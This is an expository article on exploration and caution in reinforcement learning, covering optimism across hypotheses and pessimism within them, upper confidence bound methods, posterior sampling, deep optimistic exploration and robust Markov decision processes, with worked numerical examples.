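# Optimism across models, pessimism within them: exploration and caution in reinforcement learning

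## Two kinds of uncertainty and four rules for acting on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from the consequences of their own actions. An *agent*, usually a computer program, repeatedly chooses an action, observes the outcome and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the outcome was. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, but it doesn't know at first how its surroundings will respond, and its choices determine what it learns.

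Optimism about unfamiliar actions makes such an agent explore, which leads it to both better options and bad ones. Pessimism keeps it close to what it already knows. One recurring design uses both, in that the agent is optimistic about which description of the world is true and assumes the worst about whatever that description does not specify.

### The basic terms

The simplest setting is the *bandit*, named after the slot machine. On each round the agent picks one of several actions, or arms, and receives a reward whose odds depend on the arm. Nothing carries over to the next round except what the agent has learned. A *Markov decision process* adds a situation, or state, that carries over from one step to the next. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after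 a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed so far. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it yields from a given state. In problems without an end, researchers usually multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, with γ below 1, so that the total stays finite and distant rewards count for less. In a bandit, the value of an action is its expected reward.

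*Regret* is the reward an agent loses, over a run, compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. If the best arm pays 0.8 on average and the agent collects 70 in 100 rounds, its regret is 10. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the search for algorithms with guaranteed upper limits on regret as the central problem of the classical theory. A limit that grows more slowly than the number of rounds means that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. (Traps, meaning actions with irrevocable consequences, can make any such guarantee impossible, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* treats them as an open problem.)

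Most of these guarantees also assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the descriptions the agent considers. Appel and Kosoy (2025) say in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this is often unrealistic for agents in the physical world. A family of distributions that included an exact description of physical law would be far too large for any agent to handle, because the world is computationally much more complex than the agent.

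### Chance, and two sorts of ignorance

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses the example of a biased coin. With enough flips, an agent can learn the coin's bias as precisely as it likes, but it still cannot know how the next flip will land. Uncertainty about the bias is *epistemic*, and uncertainty from the randomness of a single flip is *aleatoric*. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) draws the same distinction with arcade games. A designer may not know which game an agent will face, and that uncertainty disappears as the agent plays. In Tetris, however, the shape of the next piece stays random even for an agent that knows the game perfectly.

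When an agent knows the odds of each outcome, it can choose well by averaging over them. It can't do this if somebody swaps the coin between flips for reasons it cannot model. Suppose the agent knows that every coin in the stock lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. The agent can learn little about the next coin from past flips, and the range stays 40% to 60% however many it records. More data cannot remove this uncertainty, which differs from ordinary chance because there are no stable odds to average with.

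Kosoy's traffic example contains both kinds of uncertainty. An algorithm sets the traffic lights each day in a town with three roads. One road leads from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another leads from the same neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total number of leisure trips are unknown constants, and an algorithm can learn both by watching the traffic. But how residents divide their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the light settings, and Kosoy makes no assumption about this division. The algorithm should therefore learn the constants and prepare for any division of the trips.

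Kosoy uses the Ellsberg paradox, a thought experiment about bets, to argue against simply giving whatever is unknown a probability of one half. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour. People usually care little which colour they bet on, but they value bets on the unknown urn less. No single probability can reproduce this pattern. If red in the unknown urn has probability *q*, the red bet is worth 100*q* dollars and the black bet 100(1 − *q*). These add up to $100, so the two bets can't both be worth less than the $50 that each bet on the known urn is worth. The pattern does fit a range of probabilities. If red can have any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and each bet is valued by its worst case, both bets on the unknown urn are worth $40.

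It is contested whether such behaviour is rational. It violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom of classical decision theory that a preference between two bets must not depend on cases where both pay the same. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) nevertheless defends the behaviour, at least when the stakes are high enough.

A *hypothesis* *h* is one candidate description of the environment. For each action *a*, it permits a set *h*(*a*) of outcome distributions, called the *ambiguity set* (other authors write "credal set" or "uncertainty set"). If the hypothesis fixes the odds exactly, this set contains only one distribution. The *confidence set* ℋ contains the hypotheses that the data so far have not ruled out. Learning shrinks the confidence set but need not shrink an ambiguity set, because even a true hypothesis may not fix the odds of the next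 outcome.

Appel and Kosoy count a hypothesis as true if, on every round and after every history, the actual distribution of outcomes lies within *h*(*a*). The distribution may vary within the set, including in response to the agent's earlier actions. This makes realizability much easier to satisfy, because the agent needs only a true constraint on the world rather than a complete description of it. In one of their examples, a household robot can model its own movements with fixed probabilities but the people around it only with sets of distributions.

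### The four rules

The design that is optimistic across hypotheses and pessimistic within them chooses its action like this:

$$
a^{*} \in \arg\max_{a}\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\; \min_{P \in h(a)}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[r]
$$

Reading from the right, the formula first takes the lowest expected reward *r* under any permitted distribution *P*, for a given action and hypothesis. This is the expected reward that the action guarantees if the hypothesis is true. Next, the formula selects the hypothesis with the highest guarantee among those still in the confidence set. Finally, it selects the action for which the result is largest. Kosoy's algorithm selects the most promising hypothesis first and then its best arm, but the choice is the same because the order of two successive maximisations doesn't matter.

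Kosoy treats the opponent in the inner minimum as a mathematical way of expressing aversion to the part of the uncertainty that nobody can quantify, so using the minimum doesn't require believing in a real enemy. It does change how the agent's performance is measured. The highest expected reward an agent can guarantee under a hypothesis is that hypothesis's *maximin value*, and *robust regret* measures the agent's losses against the maximin value of the true hypothesis. Kosoy concedes that this is a weaker standard than ordinary regret, but it doesn't force the agent to do poorly in a friendly environment. An environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low robust regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest of their maximin values.

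Swapping each inner operation for its opposite gives three more rules:

- **Max-min**, the rule above: best hypothesis, worst permitted outcome.
- **Min-min**: worst hypothesis, worst permitted outcome.
- **Max-max**: best hypothesis, best permitted outcome.
- **Min-max**: worst hypothesis, best permitted outcome.

The rules' names describe how an agent treats the two layers of uncertainty. They leave out the choice of action, which always maximises. Economists use a similar name differently. In the *maxmin expected utility* of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), which Formenti reviews, "max" refers to the choice of act, and "min" to valuing each act by its worst expected utility over a set of beliefs. An agent that applies this rule to both layers of uncertainty is therefore following min-min in the naming used here.

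If every hypothesis specifies exact probabilities, the inner operation has no effect and the four rules reduce to two. Max-min and max-max both become the optimism of upper confidence bounds, the standard method for bandits. If there is only one hypothesis and its ambiguity set contains more than one distribution, only the inner operation matters, and minimising over that set gives the robust Markov decision process.

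Averaging is a fifth option, in which a Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and weighs them all instead of picking an extreme one. The smooth-ambiguity model, also in Formenti's review, describes an intermediate attitude. It averages over beliefs but marks down an act whose expected utility varies a lot between them. The extremes keep turning up in sequential problems partly for computational reasons. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) examines which attitudes to unknown transition probabilities allow *dynamic programming*, the standard technique of calculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. It considers attitudes that depend only on the distribution of the return and never rank a return lower when it is certain to be better. If the unknown probabilities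 stay the same throughout, only the worst case and the best case qualify. Averaging qualifies only if the probabilities are drawn afresh at every step.

In their counterexample for averaging, a process gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with a fixed but unknown probability *X*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. The true average value is 2 ln 2, about 1.386. Starting from that value, one step of a calculation that averages over *X* at every step gives about 1.347. This is too low because the calculation ignores that a process that has survived one step probably has a high *X*.

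### One example, worked through

An agent has three actions and two hypotheses about their rewards. Action A yields 0.6 under both. Action B yields between 0.8 and 0.9 under hypothesis 1, and between 0.1 and 0.2 under hypothesis 2. Action C yields between 0 and 0.95 under both. The reward on every round stays within the given range but can take any value in it.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | First choice |
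|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | B |
| Min-min | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | A |
| Max-max | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | C |
| Min-max | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.95 | C |
| Averaging, one round ahead | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.475 | A |

The max-min agent tries B, and a single payoff settles which hypothesis holds. Anything from 0.8 up means hypothesis 1, and the agent stays with B. A payoff of 0.2 or less means hypothesis 2, and the agent switches to A, having lost at most 0.5 compared with playing A from the start. That is its whole robust regret, however long the run. (With noisy payoffs it would need a series of tries on B instead of one.)

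The min-min agent picks A, which yields 0.6 whichever hypothesis is true. The agent therefore learns nothing, hypothesis 2 stays in the confidence set, B keeps its value of 0.1, and the agent keeps choosing A forever. A is the right choice under hypothesis 2, but under hypothesis 1 the agent earns 0.2 less per round than the maximin value of 0.8, or 20 less over 100 rounds. Game theorists call a similar pattern *self-confirming equilibrium*, the subject of Formenti's thesis, in which players respond sensibly to beliefs that their own play never tests.

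The max-max and min-max agents both choose C and are even more stuck. They test C every round, but no payoff can count as evidence against it. Suppose C returns 0 a thousand times in a row. Both hypotheses permit that, so neither is ruled out, and both still permit 0.95 on the next round. In the worst case the agent collects nothing, and over 100 rounds its robust regret reaches 80 under hypothesis 1 and 60 under hypothesis 2. Ortner (2008), in *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable*, found a related failure in Markov decision processes. An optimistic agent may make no progress because it believes some transition has a probability above zero, and no finite number of failures refutes that belief. One remedy Ortner mentions is to compare the expected reward from insisting on the transition with that from ignoring it, and to give up the belief when ignoring it has the higher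 expected reward.

Max-min and min-max are equally optimistic, with one maximum each, but they lead to opposite behaviour. Min-min is stubbornly cautious. Adding optimism across hypotheses, which gives max-min, leads the agent to try an experiment that loses at most 0.5 and may gain 0.2 or more on every later round. Adding optimism within a hypothesis instead, which gives min-max, makes the agent keep betting on C whatever the evidence. Where the optimism is applied therefore matters as much as how much there is. Data can correct misplaced optimism about questions it can settle, after some loss of reward, but not about questions it can't.

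Averaging falls in between, and its behavior depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If the agent gives the hypotheses even odds and takes the midpoint of each range, B is worth half of 0.85 plus half of 0.15, or 0.5, so an agent that looks only one round ahead prefers A. With two rounds, it can try B and then keep whichever action turned out better. The first round is worth 0.5 and the second is worth half of 0.85 plus half of 0.6, or 0.725. The total is 1.225, against 1.2 for playing A twice, so the agent tries B. If it gave hypothesis 1 only a 10% chance, it would need at least 17 rounds before trying B was better than always playing A. The max-min agent tries B however unlikely hypothesis 1 is and however few rounds remain, which is a real weakness in a short run but hardly matters in a long one.

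Max-min has another drawback. C could yield a reward of 0.95 every round, and the max-min agent would never find out, because neither hypothesis guarantees more than 0 from C. Whether avoiding C is prudent or a missed opportunity depends on which hypotheses the designer included.

### Where the line falls

Authors disagree about what belongs in which layer. Kosoy advises starting from a model with unknown parameters and sorting them by how they change. Those that don't change much over time distinguish the hypotheses, and those that can change unpredictably go into the ambiguity set. Grand-Clément's uncertainty set instead contains every transition probability that is plausible given a dataset, for instance everything within a margin of the observed frequencies, where the margin can depend on the number of observations. More data would remove much of the ignorance such a set covers. *Efficient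 Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) justifies its set on the grounds that theoretical models are simplified and observations are limited, so the same set covers both kinds of ignorance.

Other methods treat epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, together with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies one measure of risk to the agent's total return, which guards against both a mistaken model and an unlucky run. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, combine the two uncertainties into a single quantity that guides exploration.

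Following Hansen and Marinacci (2016), decision theorists distinguish three layers of uncertainty. In Formenti's summary, *risk* is uncertainty about outcomes under one fully specified belief, *ambiguity* is uncertainty about which belief in a given set is correct, and *misspecification* is the possibility that none of them is. Further evidence is supposed to resolve ambiguity in this sense, whereas an ambiguity set in the robust-bandit sense may never shrink. Despite this difference in terms, the structure is similar. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) starts from a collection of models that each have substantive reasons behind them, and then treats every one as a simplification. Its criterion, as Formenti describes it, evaluates an act cautiously around each model and then aggregates across models, which again gives an inner and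 an outer layer.

An agent that is pessimistic about both kinds of uncertainty makes the same immediate choice wherever the line between them is drawn. The worst outcome under the worst hypothesis is the worst outcome in all the sets combined, so a method that plans only for the worst case can pool the sets without changing that choice. A max-min agent's choice can depend on where the line is. If the doubt about B moves into the inner layer, so that a single hypothesis allows B's reward to be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the max-min agent values B at 0.1 and never leaves A.

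The line can also move the other way if we add a third hypothesis, identical to hypothesis 1 except that C never pays less than 0.9. C is now guaranteed to pay at least 0.9 under the most promising hypothesis, so the max-min agent tries it first. One payoff below 0.9 refutes the new hypothesis, and the agent goes on to B as before. As long as C's payoffs stay at or above 0.9, the agent keeps choosing it and collects reward that it would otherwise have missed.

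## Optimism across models: how confidence bounds drive exploration

When every hypothesis specifies exact probabilities, the max-min rule reduces to plain optimism. Researchers have studied this case since the 1980s and can show fairly precisely why optimism works there and what its success depends on.

### The upper confidence bound algorithm

For each arm, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) stores the number of pulls so far and the total reward from them. In the version that Kosoy gives, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the run lasts *N* rounds. The algorithm first pulls every arm once. After that, each round has four steps:

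1. For each arm, divide the total reward by the number of pulls *t*. This average is the estimate of the arm's mean reward.
2. Add a bonus of 2√(ln *N* / *t*) to each estimate. The sum is the arm's index.
3. Pull the arm with the highest index.
4. Add the new reward to that arm's total, and 1 to its count.

An arm can have a high index because its average reward is high or because the agent has rarely tried it. The bonus halves each time the number of pulls quadruples.

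The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random rewards is likely to be from the true mean. With this bonus, the chance that an average of *t* rewards falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus is at most 1/*N*², or one in 100 million for a run of 10,000 rounds. The index is therefore almost always at or above the arm's true mean. The confidence set contains every combination of means within these margins, and the agent acts on the most favourable one.

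Suppose two arms have means that differ by 0.2, and the agent plays 10,000 rounds. After one pull an arm's bonus is about 6.1, far more than any possible reward, so at first the agent divides its pulls almost evenly. After 100 pulls the bonus is about 0.61, and after about 921 it equals the gap of 0.2. If the averages match the true means, the worse arm's index would then equal the better arm's mean. The agent stops pulling the worse arm before that point, because the better arm's index also includes a bonus. The worse arm gets about 535 of the 10,000 pulls, and the agent earns 107 less reward than it would by always pulling the better arm.

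### Why the regret stays small

Suppose that every average stays within its bonus of the true mean. Let μ* be the mean of the best arm, and suppose the agent pulls some other arm *a* with mean μₐ. The best arm's index is at least μ*. Arm *a* had the highest index, so its index is also at least μ*. But the average of arm *a* exceeds μₐ by at most one bonus, and its index adds a second bonus on top. The loss from this pull is therefore at most two bonuses:

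$$
\mu^{*} - \mu_a \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{t_a}}
$$

Kosoy gives the intuition behind this. If the optimistic estimate is accurate, the agent gets the best result it could have hoped for. If the estimate is too high, pulling the arm narrows its confidence interval, which can't happen often because there is a limit to how much the interval can shrink.

Adding up the limit over all *T* pulls of one arm gives at most 8√(*T* ln *N*), since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√*T* is less than 2√*T*. When *K* arms share *N* pulls, the total is largest if they share them equally, which gives 8√(*KN* ln *N*). This is the bound Kosoy states, apart from an additional 3*K*. Another bound, 16*K* ln *N* / *g* + 3*K*, depends on the gap *g* between the best arm and the next best. Every algorithm loses at least √(*KN*)/10 on some bandit, so none can improve much on UCB's worst case. A slightly different version of UCB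 removes the logarithm from the worst-case bound.

The constants in the gap bound are loose. For the two arms above, the bound is about 1,480, while an agent that chose between them at random would lose only 1,000. Over a million rounds, the bound rises to about 2,217, while the random agent's loss rises to 100,000.

*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proved that UCB's regret grows at most logarithmically at every point in the run. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no algorithm can do better than logarithmic growth in the long run. Auer and colleagues also compared variants of UCB with ε-greedy, a much cruder method that usually pulls the arm with the best average and occasionally pulls one at random. They used seven bandits with two or ten arms and 100,000 pulls per run. A well-tuned ε-greedy, whose rate of random pulls fell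 over time, almost always did best. But they had given it the true gap between the best two arms, which a real agent wouldn't know, and had tuned its other parameter separately for each bandit. With poor tuning, its performance usually dropped quickly. A variant of UCB that also estimates each arm's variance did about as well in most cases without such help, although they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. So in small bandits, the practical advantage of optimism is mostly that it needs little tuning.

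### Planning in the best plausible world

In a Markov decision process, an untried option may lie many steps away, so the agent has to plan a route to it. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) extends confidence bounds to this setting with an algorithm called UCRL2. For every action in every state, UCRL2 records the average reward and how often each next state followed. It gives these estimates a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, and treats every Markov decision process within the margins as plausible.

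UCRL2 searches for the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest average reward per step. It uses a form of dynamic programming that treats the choice of model as part of the choice of action. Suppose an action has led to a good state 20% of the time, a middling one 50% and a bad one 30%, and the margin allows these figures to change by 20 percentage points in total. The algorithm moves 10 points from the bad state to the good one and plans with 30%, 50% and 20%. A robust planner with the same margin would move 10 points from the good state to the bad one. The agent follows the resulting policy until the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled, and then plans again.

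With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after *T* steps is at most

$$
34\, D S \sqrt{A\,T \log (T/\delta)}
$$

where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *D* the *diameter*. To find the diameter, take each pair of states and ask how many steps the fastest policy needs, on average, to get from one to the other. The diameter is the largest of these numbers. It matters because exploration can take the agent into a bad part of the environment, and it may need up to *D* steps to get back. In the proof, this limits the damage from a wrong transition probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so starting in the worst state rather than the best can cost at most about *D* in total reward, and a mistake about where an action leads can't cost more than that.

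Bandits have no such term, because every arm is available on every round. Jaksch and colleagues also proved a lower bound of 0.015√(*DSAT*) for large enough problems, so some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. Up to constants and logarithms, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(*DS*).

The upper bound is very weak as a practical forecast. With 10 states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.1, it only drops below *T*, the most that any agent could lose, after more than 500 million steps. More recent work has tightened such bounds for problems with more structure. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2026) studies environments in which a formula with *d* unknown parameters per step gives the transition probabilities. Its optimistic algorithm has regret of order *dH*²σ√*T* over *T* episodes of *H*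 steps, and the paper proves a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. The factor σ measures how much the value of the next state varies when the agent acts optimally. If all the likely next states are worth about the same, σ is small, because the agent loses little by misjudging their probabilities.

### Improbable hypotheses and posterior sampling

The maximum over the confidence set does not weigh members by how well they fit the data. Suppose the rewards in the bandit with 10,000 rounds have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. UCB ranks each arm by the upper edge of its interval, even though a mean at that edge makes the observed rewards 100 million times less likely than a mean equal to their average does.

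Optimism can lose a lot of reward when there are many promising but improbable hypotheses. Suppose that only one of 100 arms gives any reward. Under hypothesis 1 it is arm 1, which gives 0.8 per round. Under each of the other 99 hypotheses it is a different one of the remaining arms, which gives 0.9. Earlier evidence gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 99% but excludes none of the others. If hypothesis 1 is true, an optimistic agent pulls all 99 other arms before it tries arm 1, and so loses 99 × 0.8 = 79.2 in reward.

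In return, the agent gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on prior probabilities. Its loss is 79.2 however long the run, and it finds the best arm whichever hypothesis is true. An agent that averages over hypotheses can miss a good arm altogether if its prior gives the true hypothesis too little weight.

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling after the author who proposed it in 1933, does take probabilities into account. Before each episode the agent draws one hypothesis at random, with its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In the example it starts with arm 1 in 99 cases out of 100, and a single payoff settles the matter. Strens brought the idea to reinforcement learning as a heuristic, and *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proved regret bounds for it. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) showed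 that confidence bounds which limit the regret of a UCB algorithm also limit that of posterior sampling, even though the sampling agent never calculates them. These guarantees are weaker than guarantees for every environment because they limit Bayesian regret, which is an average over environments drawn from the agent's prior.

In experiments, posterior sampling has often done much better than UCRL2. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) offers an explanation. UCRL2 sets a separate margin for every state and action, then assumes the best of all of them at once. Suppose a value is the average of 100 independent estimates, each with a typical error of 0.1. The errors largely cancel, so the average has a typical error of 0.01. An agent that raises every estimate by 0.1 also raises the average by 0.1, which is ten times its typical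 error. In general, the excess grows with the square root of the number of states. A confidence set that allowed for the cancelling would avoid this, but finding the best hypothesis in such a set can be computationally intractable, as earlier work had shown for bandits with linear rewards. Posterior sampling only has to solve one ordinary planning problem at a time.

### What the argument needs

The regret proof assumed that the best arm's index never falls below its true mean, so the confidence bounds must be *calibrated*, meaning that they contain the true mean at least as often as their stated confidence level. If the bonus is too small, a few unlucky payoffs can push the best arm's index below that of a worse arm. The agent may then never pull the best arm again and so never get the data that would correct its mistake, in which case its regret grows in proportion to the length of the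 run. A bonus that is too large only makes the agent explore for longer.

The argument also needs realizability. Without it, the data may rule out every model close to the truth, and the most promising remaining model can be wrong in a way that more experience never corrects. Boudart and colleagues cite an earlier result in which an algorithm that assumes linear transition probabilities may suffer regret proportional to the length of the run when the assumption is false.

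The odds must also be stable, or old data will give the agent wrong estimates. However, Auer and colleagues note that their main results still hold if an arm's payoffs depend on one another, as long as its expected reward stays the same whatever came before. UCRL2 can also handle a limited number of changes in the environment if it restarts on a suitable schedule, though its regret then grows with *T* to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2. Restarting doesn't help against an opponent who sets the rewards in response to the agent's past actions. Jaksch and colleagues cite a result that such an opponent can make the agent lose a constant amount per step.

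Lastly, the agent must be able to recover from its errors. If it can enter a state that it can never leave, the diameter is infinite and UCRL2's regret bound is vacuous. Optimism then gives the agent a reason to try the action that leads there, and a single try is enough to trap it permanently.

### Optimism with neural networks

UCRL2 keeps a count for every action in every state and searches through all plausible models. Neither is feasible for a robot with dozens of continuous joint angles, or for an agent that learns from images. In deep model-based learning, a neural network predicts the result of each action, and the agent plans with these predictions. Designers often train several networks, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement between them as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

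In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) found a problem with acting on the most favourable network in the ensemble, which seems the obvious counterpart of UCRL2. They split regret into how far the agent's predicted value falls short of the best achievable value and how far it exceeds the actual value of the agent's policy. Theorists have mostly worked on keeping the first part at or below zero. With neural networks, the second part causes more trouble, because the network that predicts the highest reward is often the least accurate one. An agent that keeps exploiting that network's errors collects experience that is useless or even harmful for learning. When Pacchiano and colleagues reduced these errors, their optimistic agent matched the best model-based methods of the time on continuous control tasks but didn't clearly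 beat them.

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid searching for a favourable model. Their agent plans with the average prediction and receives a bonus for visiting states where the prediction is uncertain:

$$
\text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{epistemic uncertainty}
$$

They prove that with a large enough λ, the planned total is an upper bound on the true return of every policy, so the agent is optimistic in the same sense as UCB. The proof assumes that the uncertainty is calibrated and that the true dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions. In the experiments with neural networks, λ is tuned and the guarantee doesn't strictly carry over. The method needed about a third of the computing time of H-UCRL, an older method that lets the planner pick favourable outcomes within the model's error margins, in their tests on two small control problems.

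The benefit depends on how much guidance the reward gives. On image-based tasks, adding the bonus to Dreamer, a leading model-based agent, usually made no difference. It helped on Venture, an Atari game with rare rewards in which plain Dreamer never scored, and on a task of spinning an object with a finger. It also helped when Sukhija and colleagues penalized the agent for large movements. Plain Dreamer then made only small movements and failed the task because it never discovered what larger ones could achieve.

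A similar comparison used a radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position. In simulation, with a reward that gave frequent feedback, the optimistic and greedy agents did about equally well. On the real car, with a sparse reward, the optimistic agent learned the manoeuvre within 20 attempts. The greedy agent succeeded in only one of five training runs and learned to stay still in the others.

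In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty about long-run value directly, without a model of the environment. They traced the unreliability of earlier attempts to three faults. The estimated uncertainty often collapsed in regions between clusters of data, where the agent had never been. The random functions that researchers add to networks to create disagreement also added noise to the reward signal. Finally, the networks gradually lost their ability to adapt, which they need because the target of exploration changes whenever the agent learns something. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, addresses all three faults, in part by periodically and partially resetting the networks that guide exploration.

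In three tests without reward, where the aim was to reach as many different states as possible, DEVOTE beat all the alternatives on two and matched the best on the third. A version of SOMBRL adapted to the same learning algorithm improved on undirected exploration in all three. Thompson sampling did well only in a maze, so the advantage that Osband and Van Roy found in small problems didn't carry over to these networks. On two robot control tasks with misleading intermediate rewards, DEVOTE earned the most reward and found the real goal earliest.

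The SOMBRL and DEVOTE papers share an author, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, and their main experiments used five random seeds per task, so the exact rankings may not hold elsewhere. The regret proof for UCB relies on calibrated uncertainty estimates, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no guarantee that DEVOTE's are calibrated.

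## Pessimism within a model: planning for the worst permitted outcome

If the agent has a single hypothesis and knows that it is true, the only remaining uncertainty is within that hypothesis's ambiguity set. The agent then has no reason to explore and only has to plan for the worst outcome distribution that the hypothesis permits.

### One robust update

A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but a set 𝒫 of permitted transition probabilities replaces the single known table. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest guaranteed value:

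$$
\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]
$$

Researchers often describe the minimum as the work of an adversary who picks the probabilities after seeing the policy. Grand-Clément traces the model back to 1973, but most current work builds on papers from the early 2000s. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, give the usual motive, which is that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of these are often far from accurate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, attaches a set of distributions to every state and action and proves that the main results of dynamic programming still hold if the sets have a property called *rectangularity*.

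With that property, a planner can improve its estimate *V* of each state's value with the robust Bellman update, which *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) credits to Iyengar:

$$
V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big]
$$

Suppose the planner currently values a good state at 10, a middling one at 6 and a bad one at 0, with γ = 0.9. In some other state the agent has two actions, and each pays 1 immediately. The bold action leads to the good state 65% of the time and to the bad one 35% of the time, but the hypothesis allows up to 10 percentage points to move between them. The steady action always leads to the middling state. The update goes as follows:

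1. The worst permitted distribution for the bold action moves 10 points from the good state to the bad one. The expected next value falls from 6.5 to 5.5.
2. The bold action is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95.
3. The steady action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.
4. The state's new value is 6.4, and the agent prefers the steady action.

An ordinary planner would value the bold action at 6.85 and choose it. The robust planner sweeps through the states, updating each value using the worst permitted transition probabilities, and then repeats the sweep. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so 22 sweeps cut it to less than a tenth. Computing the inner minimum need not add much work. For one common type of set, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) gives an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity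 as the ordinary calculation.

### Rectangularity

The update minimises separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the adversary's choice for one state-action pair never restricts its choice for another. A set with this property is *(s,a)-rectangular*. An *s-rectangular* set meets a weaker condition, in which the adversary still chooses separately in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may restrict each other.

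A variation on one of Grand-Clément's examples shows the difference between (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. On every visit to a room, an agent opens one of two doors. Exactly one door hides a prize worth 1, and the hypothesis lets the prize be behind either door with any probability. An (s,a)-rectangular set treats the doors independently, so it permits both to be empty and the agent can guarantee nothing. An s-rectangular set keeps the constraint that one door has the prize. Always opening the same door still guarantees nothing, but choosing by coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 per visit. A robust agent may therefore need to randomise, which an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process never has to do.

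Rectangularity makes planning tractable because, once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary planning problem that standard dynamic programming can solve. In each state, the adversary's "action" is to choose a distribution, and its reward is the agent's loss. Grand-Clément shows that if the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the agent has a policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point.

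Convexity can change how much reward a policy can guarantee. Suppose the hypothesis permits only two possibilities, that the prize is always behind the left door or always behind the right. The agent can open a door at random on the first visit, learn where the prize is, and choose correctly from then on. Over ten visits its expected total is 9.5 prizes, compared with 5 if it chose at random every time. If the hypothesis also permits the prize to be placed at random on each visit, no policy can guarantee an expected total above 5. Uncertainty that one observation can resolve therefore belongs in the confidence set.

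Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. In the proof Grand-Clément presents, only one state pays a reward, and the adversary tries to keep the agent away from it. A constraint links the transitions out of different states, so that the longest possible absence is a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning. Deciding whether a network allows such a tour is NP-hard.

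Conversely, suppose a problem has at least two states and two actions, and its set of possible transition probabilities is closed and convex. If, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is best from all starting points at once, the set must be s-rectangular. Looser sets can work when the rewards have a special form, but many of these are equivalent to rectangular ones. Rectangularity is therefore close to a requirement for efficient planning, but it may not describe the world well. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that authors often add structure to the set to keep the problem computable.

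### How caution compounds

Suppose a robot must complete ten steps, each with an estimated success probability of 0.9, and receives a reward of 1 only if all ten succeed. Its estimated chance of earning the reward is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the adversary can move up to 0.05 of probability from success to failure at each step, the worst-case success probability per step is 0.85, and the chance of completing all ten falls to 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20.

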